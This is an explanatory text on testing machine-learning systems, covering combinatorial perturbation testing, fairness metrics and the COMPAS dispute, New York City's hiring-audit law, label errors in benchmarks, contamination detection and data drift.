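Arif and colleagues use pairs as evidence about larger combinations. Their tool, TestifAI, measures accuracy under one and two changes and predicts it under three or four. With three perturbations, each at six severities including "none", there are 216 combinations: one with no change, 15 with a single change, 75 with two and 125 with all three. The tool works as follows:

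1. Apply each of the 91 combinations with at most two changes to the test inputs, and record whether the model answers each one correctly. Work in batches of 100 and stop once accuracy has settled.
2. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the chance of a correct answer from the three severities.
3. Use the forest to predict accuracy for the 125 combinations with three changes.
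4. Answer questions about regions of the space, such as the average accuracy when blur is above level 2 and brightness is at level 5.

If the changes acted independently, testers could instead multiply the fractions of accuracy the model keeps under each one. A model that keeps 90% of its accuracy under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third would keep about 50% under all three. But a lane detector can work in fog and with motion blur separately and fail when both are present. The forest can learn such interactions from the pairs.

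Arif and colleagues tried this on five tasks, including traffic signs, street scenes and pairs of questions, and ran every combination to check the predictions. The error in average accuracy over a region was mostly small. They summarise it as less than 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. Four perturbations give 1,296 combinations, of which 171 have two changes or fewer. Predictions from those 171 were about as accurate as in the three-way case. Starting with the simplest combinations also worked better than picking the same number at random.

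The errors for individual combinations are harder to judge. More than 90% of the predictions fell within 10 points of the true accuracy, but that share includes the combinations used for training, on which the forest was nearly perfect. Up to about one in six of the three-way predictions could therefore have been off by more than 10 points.

The errors matter most under the most severe conditions. The training data included no combinations in which all three changes had severity 3 or more, and in that region the error in average accuracy reached 10.9 points on one task. Because a random forest averages outcomes from its training data, it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one there. It will therefore overestimate the model's robustness if three changes together are worse than any pair. Arif and colleagues warn that the tool can misjudge effects that don't show up in pairs, and recommend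 running a modest number of three-way tests when developers suspect such effects.

Combining changes can also make an image unreadable even to people, as when a traffic sign is darkened, blurred and overexposed. An error on such an image does not show a fault in the model. Arif and colleagues use an automatic score to estimate how unrealistic each combination looks, so that testers can exclude the worst. But in their examples, some images with the same score were recognisable and others were not, so a person still has to check where to set the cutoff.

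### What full coverage establishes

Full coverage means that the tests reached every item on a list at least once. It doesn't measure whether the model's answers were right. A test set can cover 100% of neurons, weather conditions and pairs of conditions even if the model misreads every sign. Coverage therefore has to be reported alongside accuracy, ideally with a separate accuracy figure for each condition.

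One test per item also provides very little evidence. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 photographs without an error to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate under some condition is below 1%. Showing this for each of the 1,125 pairs of settings takes at least 7,500 photographs, all read correctly, because each photograph can count towards 45 pairs. Artificial versions of a few original photographs provide less evidence than the same number of independent photographs.

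A list of conditions also leaves out any that its writers did not think of. Neuron criteria seem to avoid this problem because their list comes from the network itself, but there is only weak evidence that the items on it correspond to faults.

Low coverage of named conditions is more informative than high coverage. If a fleet's 1,000 test photographs include none taken in fog at night, the model's 90% accuracy on them is no evidence of how it performs in those conditions, however narrow the confidence interval. The developers can then collect such photographs or tell drivers not to rely on the system in those conditions.

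## Measuring bias between groups

A model that assesses people well on average may do much worse for some of them. Bias metrics measure differences in performance between subgroups, which are parts of a test set defined by an attribute such as age, sex or race.

### Four counts per group

Testers can compute the best-known metrics from a small table of counts, called a confusion table. Suppose a company uses a model to decide which job applicants to interview. Suppose too that it knows which applicants would do the job well, which in practice it rarely does. Two groups of 1,000 people apply:

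| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and invited (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable but invited (false positives) | 100 | 160 |
| Suitable but turned away (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and turned away (true negatives) | 400 | 640 |

- The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The model invites 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so the ratio for B is 0.64. This metric treats any difference in how often groups get interviews as unfair, whatever the cause. Under the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators generally take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.
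- The true-positive rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the model invites, and the false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable ones whom it invites. They are 80% and 20% in both groups. Requiring them to be equal treats it as unfair if a suitable person's chances depend on their group.
- Precision is the share of invited applicants who are suitable. It is 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Here the unfairness is that an invitation is better evidence of suitability for one group than for the other.
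- Calibration by group applies to scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. If the model gives some applicants a 70% chance of being suitable, about 70% of them should be suitable in each group. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that this metric doesn't depend on any later decision, so testers can use it where a person sees the score and no fixed cutoff applies.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that a model can have equal precision across groups without being calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose the model is calibrated, so that a score means the same thing in both groups, and the cutoff is 0.5. If the people above the cutoff mostly score 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, precision will be about 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

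### Why the metrics conflict

The model in the example recognises suitable and unsuitable people as well in group A as in group B, yet its impact ratio and precision show large gaps between the groups. The gaps arise because the base rate, the share of people who are positive (here, suitable), is a half in group A and a fifth in group B. Group B has more unsuitable applicants for the model to invite by mistake and fewer suitable ones to invite correctly. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an extreme case in which precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 as the base rate fell from one half to one in a thousand, with true- and false-positive rates fixed.

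Chouldechova links these quantities in one equation, where *p* is the base rate:

false-positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × true-positive rate

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B to have the same precision and true-positive rate, its false-positive rate must be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. An unsuitable person in group A would then be four times as likely to get an interview as one in group B. When base rates differ, a model with equal precision across groups must have unequal true-positive rates, unequal false-positive rates or both, unless it makes no false positives.

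Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked for calibration in each group, the same average score for positives in both groups, and the same average score for negatives. Call these averages *y* and *x*. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, so

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

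If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to human judges as well as software.

### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, scores of 5 or more count as higher risk:

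| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision of the higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that the errors fell unequally. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get the higher-risk label, and among those who did, white defendants were more likely to get the lower-risk one. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups, and other critics showed that the scores were well calibrated by race. ProPublica accepted that about 60% of the higher-risk labels were correct in both groups, but answered that its concern was which defendants got the incorrect ones.

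Both sides described the same table correctly. Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51% and 39%, equal precision makes some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable. She also showed that the imbalance appears at a higher cutoff that critics preferred. If precision were 60% and the false-negative rate 37% in both groups, the false-positive rates would still be about 44% and 27% by her equation. The gap that ProPublica found is therefore poor evidence that the scoring method itself treats similar defendants differently.

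Chouldechova calculates the effect of these errors under a simple sentencing rule, in which judges give three years to everyone with a higher-risk label and one year to everyone else. Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who would not, which is the two-year difference in sentences times the 21-point gap in false-positive rates. If the label led to extra support instead of a longer sentence, the same gap would benefit Black defendants. The choice of metric should therefore depend on what happens to people who get the label, and neither ProPublica's table nor Northpointe's reply settles that.

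*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its dataset. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The precision figures in the table are therefore too high, but the false-positive and false-negative rates barely change, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Fewer people noticed the figures by sex. Over two years, 47.5% of women with a high-risk score (8 to 10) reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with the same scores. By Northpointe's standard that is a problem, since the same label meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

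### Small groups and false alarms

A 10% error rate measured on the thousand foggy photographs has a margin of error of about 2 points, but the same rate measured on only 50 people has a margin of about 8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with error rates of 15% and 10%, a tester needs nearly 700 people in each group.

The true-positive rate uses only the people who are positive. If a fifth of a 50-person group is positive, the estimate rests on ten people. Baygin and colleagues calculate that a score of 70% on ten people has a 95% interval from 35% to 93%. Estimates of calibration error tend to be too high in small samples, so a small group can look badly calibrated next to a large one even when the model is equally well calibrated for both.

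Combining attributes shrinks the groups quickly. If 5% of a 1,000-person test set belong to an ethnic minority, that is 50 people, of whom perhaps 25 are women and five are women over 60. Few test sets include enough people from such a small group to support any conclusion about it, although a model may well treat its members differently from younger women or older men.

More groups also mean more comparisons. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons where no real gap exists, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the tester needs nearly twice as many people to have the same chance of detecting a real gap as without the correction.

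The impact ratio is especially prone to false alarms because it compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer picks applicants by lottery, with a 30% chance for everyone, and sorts them into 14 groups of 50. By luck alone, the highest selection rate will typically be about 41% and the lowest about 19%, a ratio below 0.5, so the lottery fails the four-fifths rule. A ratio is also hard to interpret without the counts behind it. If an employer hires four of 200 applicants from one group and three of 200 from another, the ratio is 0.75, but one more hire from the second group would make it 1.

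### Bias tests for language models

A chatbot's answers rarely fit a confusion table, so testers write inputs designed to reveal bias. One kind of test asks questions about a short passage that doesn't contain the answer. The best-known set is BBQ, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues. A passage in this style might describe a 78-year-old man and a 25-year-old man waiting at a bank's help desk, and the model would be asked which of them had forgotten his password. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds the missing fact, to check whether the model follows the evidence when it contradicts the stereotype.

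For the ambiguous versions, the score is

bias score = (share of questions given a definite answer) × (2 × share of those answers that match the stereotype − 1)

Suppose a model answers "can't tell" to 80 of 100 questions and names someone in the other 20, and 15 of those 20 answers match the stereotype. Its score is 0.2 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.1. A score of 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer. A score of 0 can mean that it never guesses or that its guesses split evenly. A model that answers "can't tell" to everything also gets 0, so testers need its accuracy on the second versions too.

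Another kind of test swaps names. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they sent employers similar résumés under names typical of Black or white Americans. Researchers now have language models screen résumés in the same way. Because the model sees each résumé under both names, the comparison is much more precise than one between different people. If a model accepts 30 of 1,000 résumés only under the first name and 10 only under the second, the gap is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. If each name had been on a different set of 1,000 résumés, with half of them accepted, the margin would be about 4.4 points.

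The results depend heavily on the set-up. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that the direction and size of racial bias in résumé screening varied with the model, its training date and the wording of the prompt, and that the bias reversed direction between generations of models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that, in audits of language-model decisions, the test instrument can affect results as much as demographic bias does. An employer should therefore repeat the test after every model update, using both its actual prompt and several variations of it.

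### Do the scores predict biased behaviour?

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and racism in people, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The correlations were weak or negative, and in some comparisons the models that behaved in the most sexist or racist way had the lowest scores on the questionnaires. One plausible reason is that developers train models to reject openly prejudiced statements, which is easier than removing bias from every judgement a model makes.

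Tests of general quality also cannot replace a bias test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 24 reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Their rank on a standard benchmark was almost unrelated to their gender bias on the pronoun test WinoGender (a correlation of −0.09) and to how well they avoided stereotypes on the StereoSet test (0.14). With only 24 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but it rules out a strong one.

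Some tests may also respond too weakly to bias. *Lost in Translation* (2026) measured how strongly ten models prefer stereotyped sentences, with and without a statement before every item that common stereotypes are true. Adding the statement raised the English score in all ten models, but by only 0.013 on average, while the highest and lowest models differed by 0.031. The researchers conclude that the models give little weight to such a preamble. An insensitive test would give the same result, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

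These studies concern questionnaires and sentence tests, so they are weaker evidence against question sets like BBQ. But they mean that a developer who cites a low bias score as evidence that a model is safe for screening job applicants needs to show that the score tracks decisions about applicants. A name-swapping test on the actual task measures those decisions more directly, though it covers only the attributes that a name can signal.

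### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion to have those tools audited yearly using the impact ratio. Each audit reports ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, this comparison can miss a large gap, because two groups can be equally likely to score above the median but very unequally likely to reach the top 5%.

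The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to act on the audit results, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also sets no standard for statistical significance. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is an odd rule because it depends on the group's share and not its size. They may leave out a group of 199 people in a dataset of 10,000, though that is enough for a rough estimate, but must include a group of two in a dataset of 100.

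Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results may be compatible, because a full audit has 23 categories. If each had an independent 4% chance of a ratio below 0.8, about 61% of audits would include at least one. Neither percentage shows how many of the low ratios reflect real differences and how many reflect small groups.

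Missing data is a bigger obstacle. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several there were far more of these applicants than known ones. If a tool selects 50 of 100 known applicants from one group, and another 100 applicants of unknown race all belong to that group, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, under assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure was 28%.

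Some audits had no clear connection to real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there are too few real records, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Others pooled records from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

Few employers publish an audit; Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, a situation *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance". According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a published audit that shows discrimination could attract lawsuits, so a company's lawyers may advise that ignoring the law is less risky. The published audits therefore probably show less bias than audits of all the tools would.

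The city did little to counter this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller. DCWP had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

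Other laws now increase the legal risk of a poor ratio. In December 2025, New York State explicitly recognised claims based on discriminatory effects without proof of intent, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Illinois went further in January 2026 and prohibited the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). These laws give employers more reason to fix a biased tool, but they may also make employers in New York City less willing to publish evidence of bias.

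### Causes, biased labels and missing people

Measuring a gap between groups doesn't establish its cause. The impact ratio of 0.64 in the opening example came entirely from a difference in how many applicants were suitable, but a model that marked down group B's names could produce the same figure. Swapping names can partly distinguish these cases, but it won't detect a model that uses postcode as a stand-in for race, which the Illinois law specifically forbids. The company could also bring the ratio to 1 without helping anyone, by turning away another 180 people from group A.

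Every metric in the opening example except the impact ratio depends on correct labels, and the labels may be biased. ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by new arrests, not by new crimes. If 30% of each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest two thirds of the reoffenders in one group and one third in the other, the recorded base rates will be 20% and 10%. A model calibrated to these records will rate the first group as twice as risky, though both reoffend at the same rate, and a calibration test against those records will not detect the problem. Methods for finding label errors are little help, since each recorded arrest really happened.

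The data is also incomplete. An employer usually doesn't learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so it can't calculate a true-positive rate. Local Law 144 doesn't cover tools that search résumé databases or invite people to apply. If such a tool shows a job mostly to men, few women will apply, but the impact ratio among applicants may still be perfect. The required audits also omit age, disability and pregnancy, all long-standing grounds for discrimination in hiring.

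The impact ratio is undefined for harms that involve no selection, such as when a chatbot assumes a nurse is a woman while helping someone with a letter. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits focus on consequential decisions such as hiring and child protection, but that people also encounter stereotypes in everyday exchanges with a model.

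## Measuring the quality of training and test data

Accuracy, robust accuracy and the error rates in bias testing all compare a model's answers with recorded labels, so wrong labels distort the scores. Suppose 60 of 1,000 test photographs have wrong labels. A model that identified every photograph correctly would score only 94%. Wrong labels can also make a worse model score higher than a better one. Model A identifies 80% of the 940 correctly labelled photographs and never repeats a wrong label, so it scores 75.2%. Model B identifies 79% of the 940, but it learned the labellers' mistakes from the training data and repeats the wrong label on half of the other 60, so it scores 77.3%.

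### Confident learning

Rechecking every label by hand is expensive, since ImageNet's test photographs alone number 50,000. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use a model's predictions to pick out the labels most worth checking. The method works as follows:

1. Get out-of-sample probabilities. Split the data into, say, five parts, train a model on four and have it predict the fifth. Repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. A model that had trained on the item might simply have memorised its wrong label.
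2. Set a threshold for each class. For "dog", this is the average probability that the model gives to "dog" on items with that label.
3. Build a table with a row for each recorded label and a column for each suspected true label. A photograph with the label "dog" goes in the "cat" column if its probability for "cat" reaches the cat threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the highest probability decides.
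4. Scale the table to the number of items with each label. The cells where the recorded and suspected labels differ then give an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
5. List that many items, starting with those whose recorded label falls furthest below the best alternative in probability, and have people check them.

The separate thresholds matter because a model can give higher probabilities to some classes than to others. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for dogs and 0.6 for cats. A photograph labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.65 counts as a suspected label error. A photograph labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.7 does not, because 0.7 is low for a model that usually gives dogs 0.9. Listing every disagreement between the model's prediction and the label would include both.

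The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. It allows for a leopard being labelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but not for a blurred leopard being mislabelled more often than a sharp one. It can also miss systematic errors. If the labellers called every wolf in snow a husky, the model would learn to do the same, and its predictions would match the wrong labels.

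People need to check the flagged labels because many turn out to be correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used a simpler rule, based on disagreement among language models, to flag cybersecurity questions. Of about 1,000 flags checked, only 23.8% identified a wrong answer in the key. Flagging also misses errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared automatic signals with expert review of 373 exam questions. The experts had found nine flawed questions, and the signals caught between two and four of them.

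### Errors in ten widely used test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten test sets of images, text and audio. They showed each suspect to five crowd workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. For the largest sets they checked a random sample of the suspects. These are six of the ten:

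| Test set | Items | Suspects checked | Confirmed | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50 million | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

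The average label error rate over all ten datasets was 3.3%. This is a minimum, because nobody had checked the labels that the method did not flag. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, they rejected the labels of 16%, which would put the total error rate for ImageNet closer to 20%.

That figure depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the 16%, the experts thought that both the recorded label and another one fitted, as with a photograph of a desk and a lamp. Without those cases, the total is about 9%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) uses a complete relabelling that also accepts any object in the photograph, and reports 11.1%.

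The 2021 study is best known for showing that corrected labels can reverse the ranking of models on part of a test set, though not on the full set. Removing the errors from all of ImageNet left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, but the ranking changed on 1,428 photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label. The large network NASNet ranked first on this subset by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Like Model B above, larger models seem to reproduce more of the labellers' errors.

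Northcutt and colleagues then deleted correctly labelled photographs at random to see how common such errors would have to be to affect the overall ranking. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once the relabelled photographs made up 9% of the set instead of 2.9%. This supports a warning about messier real-world data, but the relabelled subset was biased because it included only photographs on which the workers had preferred the alternative suggested by ResNet-50's own predictions. That favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second on the subset, and probably similar networks too.

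### Audits of current benchmarks

Label error rates can be much higher in tests that are designed to be hard. Benchmark makers often keep only the items that current models get wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong if the label is wrong. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet, where all 66 standard classifiers failed on 3.8% of the photographs. Of these, 61% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all photographs. By those figures, this filter keeps about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of photographs kept, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

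The published benchmark ImageNet-Hard has the same problem. It contains photographs that a model failed to identify in any of 324 zoomed views, and 32% of those taken from ImageNet itself have no correct label among the accepted answers. In ImageNet-A, another hard set, one annotator judged only 10% of the labels wrong. People picked out the clear photographs after the set was filtered for model errors, which probably helped.

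Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that its makers kept because leading language models had failed them. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts and models checked every question. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some revisions concern only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

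On the corrected set, the scores of seven models rose by about 8 to 12 points. Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% to 48.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%. The gap between them narrowed by almost four points, but the order of the seven models stayed the same. Part of the rise could come from the checking process. The reviewers used answers from leading models as evidence, which may have biased the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give.

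Coding benchmarks have a similar problem in the software tests that grade each answer. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that the model o3 did not reliably solve. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of these had serious flaws, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that the task did not specify.

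OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, audited it later, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so even if the leading model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Flawed tasks can therefore raise scores as well as lower them, for example when a lax grader accepts an incomplete fix.

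Large multiple-choice sets have fewer errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular general-knowledge exam, contain errors. Its own audit of 15 Arabic test sets removed 5.3% of 69,168 items. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across the sets, so an average error rate is a poor guide to any one benchmark.

### Finding errors from many models' answers

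Once many models have taken the same test, auditors can look for wrong labels without training a model of their own. On a difficult question with a correct key, stronger models do better than weaker ones. On a question with a wrong key, stronger models match the key less often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test using the formula

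P(model *m* matches the key on item *i*) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* the item's difficulty, *a* how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. *c* is roughly the chance of a match for a very weak model, and *d* the chance for an extremely strong one. The researchers fit each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0, and flag the item if the second curve fits the answers better.

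One study used the answers of 114 models to flag 874 of about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 weighed the judgements of several strong models and classed 81% of the flagged items as wrong or lacking a single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. The 81% therefore measures agreement with AI judges, not with people. Many of the errors came from older datasets that the benchmark makers had copied without rechecking.

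The choice of judge can change the error count several-fold. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of a test set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. Among 450 flagged pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three AI judges agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. Preferences have no objective answer to check against, so even very good judges would still disagree on some pairs.

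Land and Bikel also found that Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model, matched the wrong labels 78% of the time, while similar models averaged 38%. Greater ability is unlikely to explain agreement with incorrect labels. The model may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. If a model has memorized the answers to a share *s* of the questions and its accuracy on the rest is *a*, its score is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *a*. A model that has memorized 20% of the answers and has 60% accuracy on the rest therefore scores 68% rather than 60%. Duplicates within a test set make the confidence interval too narrow, as do prompts built from the same template.

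Language models learn from web text, which can include the benchmarks used to test them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which developers have not yet trained to chat, by showing each one a few items from a benchmark and letting it continue writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and their official solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9%. Comparing these two models on HumanEval would therefore give very little information about their programming ability.

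OpenAI found similar signs in SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. In another case, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden grader required but the task description left out, and cited the software version that introduced it.

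Developers with access to the training data can search it directly for long runs of words shared with the test, or for images that are nearly identical. This misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually have only the model, and they have a few options:

- They can check how predictable the test text is to the model. A method called Min-K% Prob looks only at the words that the model considered least likely. Unfamiliar text usually contains some surprising words, and memorised text contains few.
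- They can give the model part of an item and see if it completes the rest word for word.
- They can compare its score on the benchmark with its score on similar questions written later.

None of these methods is dependable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several detection methods on models whose training data was at least partly known, and they were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). None could reliably tell which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that Min-K% Prob and word-overlap searches weaken when the training data contains reworded questions. Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained such models on benchmark questions with worked reasoning, and memorisation-based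 detectors found almost no trace of this training.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes two causes of failure in contamination audits. The "clean" comparison text may differ from the test items in topic or style, so the detector responds to that difference instead of to leakage. The audit may also be too small to detect the share of items that leaked. A finding of "no contamination" is therefore useful only if the auditors state the smallest share of leaked items they could have detected. Records of the training data are better evidence, but few developers publish them.

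Testing a model only on questions published after its training data ended avoids the need to detect leaks. *LiveMedBench* (2026) scored 38 models on medical cases and then on only those cases published after each model's training data ended. On the newer cases, 32 models did worse. The largest drop, for Kimi-K2, was 3.99%. That is small next to the differences between models on most benchmarks, and leakage may not explain all of the drop, because medical knowledge also goes out of date and the newer cases may be harder. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that leaks can raise scores without changing the order of a leaderboard.

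### Representativeness and drift

A test set with perfect labels and no data leakage can still misrepresent the conditions in which the model will be used. The model can then do well in development but poorly in use, which Ben Braiek and Khomh call train-serving skew. Conditions can also change after release, which is known as drift.

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of drift. The tester sorts a feature into bins, works out the share of the original data ("expected") and of the recent data ("actual") in each bin, and adds up

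PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Suppose the fleet took half of its original photographs by day and half by night, and the recent ones split 70/30. Then

PSI = (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.17

By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates a minor shift between two distributions and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift, so 0.17 is moderate. These cut-offs have no fixed relation to a model's accuracy.

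A two-sample test instead measures how easily chance alone could produce the observed difference if both samples came from the same source. With 20 photographs in each sample, a shift from 10 taken by day to 14 could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 in each, a shift from 500 to 700 could not. The PSI is 0.17 in both cases. With a million photographs in each sample, a shift from 50% to 50.3% is statistically clear but has a PSI of about 0.00004 and would rarely matter.

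Small samples also inflate the PSI. When nothing has changed, its average value is roughly (number of bins − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *n* and *m* are the sample sizes. With ten bins and 100 photographs in each sample, that is 0.18, higher than the PSI for the real shift in the example. Testers need both measures, one to estimate the size of a change and the other to assess whether it is real.

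Neither measures how the change affects accuracy. Suppose the sign-reader is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 85% of night-time ones, which gives 90% on the original mix. After the shift to 70% daytime, its accuracy rises to 92%. A shift to 70% night-time would have the same PSI, but accuracy would fall to 88%.

A low score does not guarantee that the model is still accurate, either. If a new type of sign grows from 0.1% to 0.6% of the photographs, the PSI is about 0.01, even if the model misreads every one of these signs and some of them mark level crossings. The inputs can also stay the same, giving a PSI of zero, while the right answers change, as when a bank revises its definition of fraud. Testers usually compute drift one feature at a time, so they can miss changes in how features combine, such as fog becoming more common at night and rarer by day. Drift scores are useful as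 a prompt to collect and label new data, and only the labelled data can show whether accuracy has changed.

### What ISO/IEC 5259 asks organisations to measure

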